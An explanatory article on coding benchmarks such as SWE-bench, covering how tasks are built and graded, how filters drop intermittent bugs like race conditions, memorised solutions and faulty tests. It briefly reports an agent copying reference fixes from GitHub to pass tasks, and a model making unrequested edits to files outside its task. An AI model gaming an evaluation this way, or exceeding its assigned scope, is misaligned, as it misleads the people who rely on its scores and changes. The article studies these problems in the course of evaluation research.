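# Why public coding benchmarks miss rare failures in proprietary software

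## How a coding benchmark works and what a deployment needs to know

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with automatic grading. AI developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. The best-known family is SWE-bench ("software engineering benchmark"). Its tasks come from real projects, mostly open-source ones whose code anyone can read, and the main score is the percentage of tasks an agent solves. The top score was about 2% in 2023. In 2026, it reached 97% on a later, cleaned-up subset of the tasks.

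Companies that let agents change their private code also look at these benchmark scores. But the scores carry little information about some of the failures these companies have most reason to fear, which are rare and appear only under particular timing or load. A score of 97% is easy to misread as a measure of safety.

### One task from start to finish

Django is an open-source Python framework for building websites. A user reported that its username check accepted names ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. That report became a SWE-bench task, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix. The check compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python, the final `$` matches at the very end of a text and also just before a newline that ends the text, so the check accepted both "alice"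 and "alice" followed by a newline. The human developers changed only two lines, replacing `$` in each with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

To turn this into a task, the benchmark's builders give the agent only the text of the issue and the repository (the project's full set of files) as it was just before the repair. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average issue length of 195 words and an average codebase of 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the code to change. The agent returns a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The builders withhold the developers' own change, the reference fix, which averages 32.8 lines across 1.7 files.

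A script then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. For the username task, such a test submits a name with a trailing newline and checks that Django rejects it. Regression tests pass both before and after a correct fix, and would catch a patch that fixes the newline bug but also rejects usernames containing a dot. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, 40% have two or more, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works. The script never compares the agent's patch with the reference fix, so the agent may fix the bug differently.

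A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes, so a patch that breaks one regression test scores zero, the same as an empty patch. The resolve rate is the share of tasks an agent resolves. With one attempt per task, it is called pass@1.

Developers often run each task several times and publish the average, which doesn't show how consistent the agent is on each task. An average of 80% could come from an agent that solves the same 80% of tasks every time, or from one that solves each task 80% of the time. The measure pass^k, the probability of success on all of k independent attempts at a task, distinguishes them. With k = 5, the first agent still scores 80%, while the second drops to 0.8⁵, about 33%. Real agents seem to fall somewhere in between. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic found in September 2026 that a given model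 solves about two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. On the remaining third, a second run may well end differently from the first.

### A billing service that sometimes charges twice

The Django bug is easy to reproduce because it occurs every time, for anyone, in a fraction of a second. For comparison, an invented company bills its customers through a private service. The service puts unpaid invoices in a queue, and a program called a worker takes them off one at a time. The worker reads each invoice's status and, if it is "unpaid", sends a charge to the card processor and then writes "paid".

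This is safe with one worker. But suppose the company adds a second worker to get through the queue faster, and the queue occasionally gives both workers the same invoice. Usually the second worker reads the status after the first has changed it to "paid", and skips the invoice. But if the second worker reads the status after the first has read it and before the first has updated it, both see "unpaid" and both charge the card. Programmers call this a race condition. If it affects about one invoice in 10,000, a company that sends 10,000 invoices a day double-charges roughly one customer a day.

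A *fault*, or bug, is a defect in the code, in this case the unguarded gap between checking the status and updating it. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour that occurs when something triggers the fault, in this case the second charge on a customer's card. The distinction matters for counting because this one fault produces about thirty failures in a month.

An *intermittent bug* causes failures on some runs but not others, even when the input looks the same. If such a bug charged an invoice twice yesterday, a developer who replays that invoice will almost certainly see a single charge.

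Detecting failures also requires an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether a run succeeded or failed. In the Django task, the hidden tests are the oracle. The billing company could use a nightly query that flags any invoice with more than one successful charge. Without such a query, it relies on customers to notice duplicate charges on their bank statements.

The service is also part of a *proprietary codebase*, source code that an organisation keeps private, with its own tools, conventions and services. For example, the company's home-made queue occasionally delivers an invoice twice, and no public manual mentions this.

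The company may ask an agent to fix the fault that causes the double charge, or the agent may introduce that fault itself.

### How fast the scores rose

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes OpenAI's 2021 benchmark HumanEval, which consisted of 164 handwritten problems that asked for Python functions. OpenAI's Codex model scored 28.8%. Two years later, SWE-bench set tasks in whole repositories instead of asking for single functions. To build it, Jimenez and colleagues filtered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects down to 2,294 tasks. The best model they tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. It could not explore the code itself and read only the files that a simple text search picked.

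OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes, and some issue descriptions were too vague to act on, so the company had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500. The result was the standard coding benchmark for about eighteen months, but it is fairly narrow. Brand and Denain (2025) noted in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the reviewers had rated 91% of the tasks as less than an hour's work for an engineer who knows the code, and that nearly half of the tasks come from Django.

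By February 2026 progress in the top score seemed to have slowed, with a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then stopped reporting the benchmark because an audit had found faulty tests and memorised solutions. Scores kept rising, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. On September 1, 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent tester, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated.

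*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be harder than its predecessor and closer to commercial work. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with reference fixes that average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from private code bought from startups. Each task adds a list of requirements to the issue text, along with any function names the tests depend on. In the paper's tables, the best model on the public tasks resolved 43.6% of them, and the best on the startups' code resolved 17.8%.

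That headroom also shrank, with scores on the public set rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The starting figure is well below 43.6%, probably because the models and the limits on each run differed. In the same audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The newest published scores date from September 2026, when Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 81.2%, Opus 5 at 79.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%.

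The models that lead at the end of 2026 have largely left the family behind. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, has no SWE-bench row at all. Its two coding rows are FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, and FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering projects from the company Proximal:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
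| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |

If the past is any guide, these numbers will look quaint within a year.

### Two questions that need separate answers

A resolve rate measures whether an agent can do a given kind of task, which is worth knowing. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own. Models have since saturated the benchmark. Memorised solutions account for some of the climb from 2%, but models have also improved substantially.

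Public benchmarks are also useful for comparing models, provided the setup stays the same. The scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions given to a model, can change a score substantially. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for *SWE-bench Verified*, and scores improved significantly. Vals AI therefore gives every model the same single tool, a command line. Even so, its top three models resolved 485, 482 and 481 of 500 tasks, which is too close to rank them. Their costs differed more, at $1.29 per task for Opus 5 and $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

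Model rankings can also reverse depending on the type of work. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by seven points in a combined index from Artificial Analysis (2026), but on DeepSWE, one of the index's component benchmarks, it scores 68% to Sol's 72%.

A benchmark can track progress over time only if models can still improve their scores on it, which is why the Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard from SWE-Bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). A fixed task set can also catch regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. Fable 5.1 scored 2.6 points below its predecessor on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1. Anthropic traced the drop to small, unrequested edits in files outside the task, which the benchmark counts as failures even when the edits are correct. A team about to replace one model with another would want to know about this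 change in behavior.

A company deploying a coding model needs to know how often the model's changes will cause harm in its own code, with its own traffic and customers. This is a rate, such as double charges per 10,000 invoices, under the mix of requests and conditions the system encounters in actual use. A resolve rate can't provide it because it is the share of benchmark tasks the model resolved, so it counts neither harmful events nor the operations in which they could occur.

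If an agent has a 97% resolve rate, the other 3% of its patches failed a test. A company with similar tests would stop most such patches before release and lose some time. Most harmful changes are among the patches that pass, so the 3% failure rate doesn't measure how often the agent does damage. Brand and Denain warn that a patch can pass the provided tests and still introduce a new bug that the tests do not cover.

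Suppose the billing company files a ticket that reads "invoices take too long to process", and the agent adds the second worker. A new test checks that two workers empty the queue faster than one, while the old tests charge one invoice at a time. All of them pass, so the task is resolved by SWE-bench rules and the agent's score goes up. The first double charge happens a day or so after release. Even if a test did catch the fault, the score wouldn't reflect how serious it is, because every task counts the same, whether the fault garbles a log message or takes money from customers.

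A model's resolve rate is probably related to how often its code fails in rare ways. A model that understands code better presumably writes fewer race conditions, at least when it has reason to look for them. But the resolve rate does not show how many fewer, so that has to be measured separately. Michels and colleagues found that models which generate code reliably are still weak at detecting faults, so a company cannot assume that a model good at writing code is equally good at finding faults in it.

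## How turning bugs into benchmark tasks removes the intermittent ones

One way to measure how agents handle rare failures would be to put bugs like the billing company's double charge into a benchmark. Benchmark builders take bugs from the history of real projects, which surely includes some race conditions, and discard every bug they can't package and grade automatically. They don't set out to exclude bugs like the double charge, but it would probably be discarded at almost any step of this process.

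### From millions of changes to thousands of tasks

For the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it and it both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They also required at least one fail-to-pass test. Later builders have automated this recipe and added to it. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, applied it to 20 programming languages and counted what remained after each step:

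| Requirement | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Links to a reported issue | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Runs, and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| Has a clear issue text | 33,049 |
| Gives the same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

Only the last step targets unstable tests, and it removes just 970 tasks, or 3% of those that reach it. Earlier steps have probably already removed many intermittent bugs, though the number may also be low because such bugs are rare. A developer who fixes a race condition may have no test to submit with the fix, since a test that fails one time in a thousand is of little use to colleagues. A pull request without tests is excluded immediately.

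Each task also has to run inside a single Docker container, a sealed bundle of a program and everything it needs. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their coverage of systems with multiple services, external databases or queues. The billing service is made up almost entirely of these components.

### The filters at Google

Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the same process inside Google, building GITS-Eval from the company's internal issue tracker in four phases. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* gives a reason for each filter.

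The first phase selects bugs in Google's main repository that were patched in the summer of 2024 and reported at most a year earlier. Each bug must have exactly one patch, which must belong to no other bug. This makes it clear which change to test, but intermittent bugs can easily take more than one attempt to fix. If the billing company first adds a short delay between the workers, sees the duplicates return three weeks later and then adds a lock, the bug has two patches, so the phase excludes it. The phase also excludes bugs reported from outside the company, such as one that a customer found on a bank statement.

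The second phase keeps bugs for which a test can show whether a fix is plausible. It excludes patches to files that are hard to test, including SQL (the language of database queries), web page layouts and configuration files. For a bug that a person reported, the patch must also change at least one test file and one source file. Two good repairs for the double charge are a database rule that forbids two successful charges for the same invoice, which a developer would probably write in SQL, and a longer timeout on the queue, which is a line in a configuration file.

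The third phase limits patches to fewer than 150 lines and drops bug reports with screenshots. It also drops human-reported bugs that link to Google's platform for integration tests, which run several components together and tend to be slow. A fault in how two services interact may show up only in such a test. *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about maintaining tests, sets a much stricter time limit, accepting only projects whose test suite finishes within 30 seconds.

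In the final phase, Rondon and colleagues sampled from the remaining bugs and ran their tests, which had to fail before the developers' patch and pass after it. They removed any flaky bugs to ensure "consistent reproducibility", but do not say how many times they ran the tests. They also reviewed the bugs by hand and removed those whose tests require an exact name or string that an agent could not have known. That left 178 bugs, 78 reported by people and 100 by automated tools.

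The team compared SWE-bench with 2,000 Google patches from the end of the second phase, before the size limit and the flakiness rule could skew the comparison. Google's patches touch up to twice as many files, and their edits are further apart. Only about 40% are under 100 lines, while almost all SWE-bench patches are. The team set the size limit at 150 lines because 90% of bug fixes in a broad internal set are smaller, but given these figures, the limit may well have removed more than a tenth of the patches. Google's bug reports also give fewer clues about where in the code to look. About 60% of SWE-bench issues contain at least two terms that look like names from the code, compared with 18% at Google.

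Rondon and colleagues then tested a simple agent called Passerine, which made 20 attempts at each bug. They call a patch plausible if it passes the tests that reproduce the bug, and valid if a manual review finds it equivalent to the developers' fix. The table gives the share of bugs with at least one such patch among the 20:

| Source of the report | Bugs | Plausible patch | Valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
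| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order analyser | 50 | 68% | 24% |

Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The gap between plausible and valid patches is still informative because it depends on the tests as well as the model.

The two groups of machine-reported bugs also show how an intermittent fault can pass the filters. Sanitizers are tools that check a running program for errors such as reads outside an array and data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination. A sanitizer can often report a data race on a run that produces the right answer, so the report is repeatable even if the failure is intermittent. The billing company could not rely on this, because its two workers collide in a database and a sanitizer checks memory inside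 one program.

The test-order analyser finds tests whose result depends on which tests ran before them. If the order varies from run to run, these tests seem to fail at random. Once the analyser has found an order that triggers a failure, running the tests in that order reproduces it every time, so the bug can become a benchmark task.

But this makes the grading weaker, because Rondon and colleagues checked each patch only on the one test order given in the report, which they say may be too lenient. Of the 34 test-order bugs with a plausible patch, 22 had no valid patch, compared with 8 of 39 for the sanitizer bugs. Some of those patches may have made the test pass in the reported order without removing its dependence on order.

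### What repeated runs do to a bug's chances

Suppose a bug makes a test fail on a fraction q of runs, and a benchmark builder keeps the bug only if the test fails on all n runs of the unfixed code. If the runs are independent, the builder keeps the bug with probability qⁿ. The builder always keeps a bug that makes the test fail every time. With n = 3, the probability is 0.125 for a bug with q = 0.5 and 0.001 for one with q = 0.1.

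The billing fault affects about one invoice in 10,000, so a test that sends 1,000 invoices through the two workers fails with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.095. It fails in all three stability checks less than once in a thousand tries. To make the test fail on 99% of runs, a developer would have to send about 46,000 invoices. The bug would then almost certainly pass the stability check, but the test might well be too slow for the benchmark.

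The formula holds only if the builder reruns the unfixed code, and many stability checks don't do that. Badertdinov and colleagues run each task three times, both before and after the fix, and keep it only if every test result stays the same across runs, so n = 3. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of failures in projects' automated checks, re-executed both the failing version and the fix and excluded inconsistent cases. A bug in that set must have caused a failure once in the project's own history and again on re-execution, so n is at least 2.

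Other builders rerun only the fixed code. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) ran the reference fix three times in separate containers and required identical results, to eliminate tests that depend on timing. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues ran the tests with the reference fix "several times" and dropped problems that did not pass consistently. An intermittent bug can survive this check if the fix is sound, because the test then passes every time. But the test must also fail on the unfixed code. If the builder runs it there only once, the chance of keeping the bug is about q, which for q = 0.1 is a hundred times higher than under the three-run rule.

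Runs on the same machine may not be independent either. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts by language models, describes a SWE-bench task with a test that was flaky on some machines and not on others. Suppose a fault causes a failure every time on one machine in ten and never on the rest, so the average failure rate q is 0.1. A builder who requires a failure in all three runs, and does them all on one machine, keeps the bug with probability 0.1. If the runs were independent, the probability would be 0.1³, or 0.001. When q varies between machines like this, qⁿ with the average q understates the chance that a bug is kept.

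### SWE-sweep and bugs without a report

In all the repair benchmarks so far, the agent starts with some account of a failure that a person or a tool has already noticed. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026), published on November 30 by a team led from Meta, gives the agent a whole repository with many real bugs and no account of them. The agent has to find and fix as many as it can.

The team began with 704,386 candidate bugs from 100 open-source repositories. Basic filters, such as requiring a bug fix with tests, left 146,520. The team then looked for a past version of each repository in which as many of the bugs as possible existed at once. The fixes often came years after that version, and most of the patches did not apply to it, which cut the number to 19,470. Of these, 9,057 could be reproduced by running the tests, and 4,068 passed quality control.

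For quality control, Lieret and colleagues ran each bug's hidden tests ten times with the reference fix in place and kept the bug only if all of them passed every time. Before the fix, the tests only had to fail when the team checked that the bug was there. An intermittent bug with a sound fix therefore has a much better chance of being kept than if its tests had to fail ten times in a row. That chance would be q¹⁰, or one in ten billion for a bug with q = 0.1.

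The team also ran each repository's existing tests ten times and ignored any that did not always pass. This keeps random failures from counting against agents. But if a race condition in the product made one of the ignored tests flaky, an agent could make the race worse without losing points.

Another filter removed bugs that an agent could not recognise from the repository alone. Three language models judged whether the documentation, existing tests or other parts of the code show that the behaviour is wrong, and any one of them could reject a candidate. This removed 40% of the candidates. Most of those were requests for new features, so the filter seems reasonable. Four of the researchers also reviewed a sample of 50 accepted bugs, and at least three agreed on 49 before seeing the models' reasoning. But some faults are visible only to someone who knows how other systems behave. For example,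 the billing code looks fine to a reader who assumes that the queue delivers each invoice once. Lieret and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may exclude meaningful bugs, and that they did not assess how important each bug is.

At least one race condition did become a benchmark task. In go-git, a library for working with code repositories, simultaneous lookups could modify the same table and crash the program. The Go language deliberately stops a program when it detects this kind of collision. This gives the test an obvious failure to check for, unlike a bug that charges a customer's card twice.

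The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 4.7% of the 4,068 bugs. Claude Opus 5, which resolves 97% of SWE-bench Verified, managed 1.3%. To find out what made the tasks so hard, the team gave Sol different amounts of help on 20 of the repositories, with 684 bugs:

| Help given to the agent | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% |
| Exact lines to change | 19.2% |
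| Exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% |
| Original issue reports | 75.3% |
| Issue reports and exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% |

With the issue reports, the same model fixed about sixteen times as many bugs in the same code. So it could repair most of them, but without the reports it didn't know they were there. Even with the exact lines and a separate run for each bug, Sol resolved fewer than four in ten, because it still had to work out what was wrong with those lines. The issue reports helped far more, presumably because they describe the wrong behaviour.

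The agents' actions support this. By its 140th action, Sol had read 18.5% of the files that the reference fixes change, but had fully repaired only 1.7% of them. It had evidently opened many files without recognising or fixing the bugs in them.

The benchmark counts only bugs that somebody reported and fixed, so the 4.7% is not the share of all real bugs that an agent can find. Language models that reviewed Sol's patches counted roughly 4,000 attempted bug fixes, but Sol resolved only about 190 of the benchmark's bugs. The other attempts may have targeted real bugs that no one had reported, as well as harmless code that the agent misjudged. The reviewing models were not asked to check whether the fixes were correct.

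Google's results suggest the same thing, although its machine-reported and human-reported bugs differ in kind as well as in how well the reports describe them. Machine-written reports usually explain how to reproduce the failure. When Passerine failed to find a plausible patch, it had still edited the right file in 53.8% of attempts on machine-reported bugs, compared with 3.5% on human-reported ones.

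At the billing company, an agent's ability to fix the double charge therefore depends heavily on whether someone has described it. Once the nightly query flags two charges for one invoice, the agent has something like an issue report. If one agent has just added the second worker and another is reviewing the change, the reviewer has no report. It does know which lines are new, so its situation is perhaps closest to the 39.2% row, though reviewing a new change is a different job from searching for old bugs.

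### The case for dropping flaky tasks

Benchmark builders have good reason to insist on stable tests. If the double charge became a task with a test that fails on 10% of runs, an agent that submitted an empty patch would pass 90% of the time. A correct patch could also fail because of an unrelated flaky test, and two agents' scores could differ by chance. In training, where developers reward a model for passing tests, an unstable test would sometimes reward it for doing nothing. Badertdinov and colleagues, who built their dataset for training, give the need for stable rewards as one reason tests should be reliable.

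Unreliable tests were a problem in early benchmarks. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that 34 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, had flaky tests, so the same solution could pass on one run and fail on the next. *SWT-Bench* (2024) finds that in 311 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, the reference fix caused errors or did not reliably pass.

Dropping unstable tasks is sensible, then, for comparing models. But a stability filter removes tests regardless of why they are unstable. If a test is unstable because it depends on the clock or the network, and the product works correctly, removing it loses almost nothing. But if the product has a real intermittent fault that the test sometimes catches, removing the test makes the score more consistent by leaving out a kind of bug that companies care about. The remaining tasks therefore shouldn't be treated as a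 representative sample of bugs, even though filtering makes grading fairer.

Benchmark designers can also keep unstable tasks, but they need to grade them carefully. *Large Language Monkeys* ran the flaky test suites 11 times, took a majority vote, and found the same overall trend with and without those tasks. Majority voting works when a good patch occasionally fails for unrelated reasons, but it gives the wrong answer when the bug itself is intermittent. If an unfixed bug shows up in 10% of runs, the test will pass at least 6 times out of 11 in more than 99.9% of cases, and the bug will be graded as fixed. Even one failure caused by the bug shows that the patch didn't work.

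A better approach is to run the tests many more times. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that repairs flaky tests at Uber and evaluates it on real flaky tests from the company's code. The evaluation ran each test 1,000 times to capture a failure, and used Go's race detector to randomize the timing. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs will almost certainly appear at least once in 1,000 runs, and one that occurs in 0.1% of runs has about a 63% chance of appearing. On one machine, 1,000 runs take about 17 minutes for a one-second test and about a week for a ten-minute integration test.

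A few repeated runs don't guarantee that a test is stable. A test that fails 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so it will usually pass SWE-sweep's check. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) ran each test 10,000 times and warned that even this might miss some rare flaky tests. Three or ten runs therefore mostly remove tests that fail often, and some rare flakiness stays in the benchmark.

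Builders could keep the main score stable and publish the unstable tasks as a separate set, running each patch many times. Reporting what the filters remove would also help. Badertdinov and colleagues report that 970 tasks failed their stability check, but not how many had a faulty test and how many had a real intermittent bug.

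## Memorised solutions and faulty tests in public benchmarks

A benchmark score can also misstate how well agents fix the ordinary, repeatable bugs that remain after filtering. The model may have seen the solution in training, or the tests may grade its patch wrongly. These errors can make agents look better or worse than they are. A company like the billing company has most reason to worry about weak tests, because only these let a harmful change count as a success.

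### How solutions end up in training data

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because AI developers train models on recent copies of public code, and a recent copy of Django already contains the repaired username check. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source repositories in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. More than half of the reference fixes were still in place in those repositories.

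In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether other models had memorised SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, then had 15 turns to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the details. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the responses contained, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the reference fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Given only the identifier of the username task, Gemini wrote out the fix with the right line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the experiment shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores.

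A model can pass an unfair test by remembering details that the task leaves out. In one Django task, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue text does not ask for. An agent that has never seen the fix would have to guess the name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which it knew from Django's release notes. OpenAI gives this as an example of the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible.

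Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, no model got much more than half right. Some issues mention the file, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded those issues. In another test, eight models saw the code just before each of the developers' edits and had to continue it. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one edit exactly on 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, though some edits may have been short enough to guess.

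*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on scores by disguising the code. The researchers reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the program does. For example, they might rename `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`. The resolve rates of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise didn't change the resolve rate on tasks created after the models' release, so the drop probably isn't just because disguised tasks are harder. The models took more actions on the disguised code, and over 80% of the extra actions were for navigating it, which an agent new to a company's private code also has to do. Most of the four models were small, such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the drop may be different for the top-ranked models.

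Contamination seems to matter less for newer models. Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated tasks from two benchmarks and recalculated the scores of the ten leading submissions. On medium-difficulty tasks (one to four hours of work in SWE-bench Verified), resolve rates fell by more than 20% of their original value. This drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. The figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has at most about 45 tasks of this length.

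An agent can pass a benchmark task by downloading the fix, even if it hasn't memorised it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

### Correct fixes that fail the tests

The February audit also covered the tests. OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

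In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too strict because they required details of the developers' own solution. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, produce diagrams that show the types programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so if a working solution uses another name, the tests crash before checking anything.

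In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one task is based on a pull request that fixed three bugs in one function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose from those a model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI described these as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. Yet Claude Opus 5 resolved all but 15 of the 500 tasks in September 2026, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered some of the missing details, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, or guessed them from the surrounding code, and its score doesn't distinguish between the two. If it guessed them, some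 of the tasks were easier than the reviewers thought.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The estimate of about 30% lies between these figures, but it could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

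Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, went through all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and discarded 89, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the disputed cases. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix had to solve the new version from the text alone. The table counts each task once, under its main defect:

| Main defect | Tasks | Effect |
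|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | 247 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 141 | Correct patches fail |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution | 22 | Task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Mixed |

Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, compared with the 79.2% that Anthropic reported on the old one. The runs differed in other ways, but broken tasks probably explain much of the gap.

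Other checks have also found many tests that reject valid solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training. For each suspected fault, an AI agent had to write a patch that followed the task description and then show that the tests rejected it. The agent did this on 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, although the two model families used for checking gave different results on 128 of them.

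Tests that reject correct patches make agents look less capable than they are. This makes models harder to compare, but it doesn't hide harmful changes. Contamination makes agents look more capable than they are. A memorised fix is usually correct, so the patch does no harm, but it is poor evidence that the agent could fix a bug it has never seen.

Errors from memorised solutions and faulty tests can partly cancel out in the total score, but this does not make the score more accurate. Some models have memorised more solutions than others, and those models are more likely to pass strict tests.

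### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests are harder to find because they cause no visible failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it missed any task where a weak test accepted a wrong patch from o3 on every run. In SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers named low test coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

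One task that Dan and colleagues discarded requires a cache, a store that keeps data ready for reuse, in a program called Flipt. The tests check only what happens when there is an error, so a cache that never saves or finds anything would pass.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied the passing patches of three agents that had resolved between 53.0% and 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the team ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. For example, one patch changed how Django encodes session data, so the existing decoder could no longer read it.

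They then had a language model write new tests that would pass with either the reference fix or the agent's patch, but not both. These tests exposed different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, so the team examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't say what the program should do. They estimated that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' resolve rates by just over six percentage points. Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else. A company would especially want to know about these, because whoever asked for the change would see it working.

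Other teams have strengthened the tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to generate extra tests and checked by hand every case where a patch and the reference fix gave different results. One task is to make Seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data when it fits a curve. The original test has gaps in both the x and y values, and a patch that passed it crashed when only the x values had a gap. The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests let wrong patches pass, and 92 of the 584 patches that passed those tests were wrong.

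*UTBoost* also found that the benchmark's script misread the results of some tests whose log entries ran over more than one line. With a corrected script, 79 patches that had counted as passes in SWE-bench Verified were failures.

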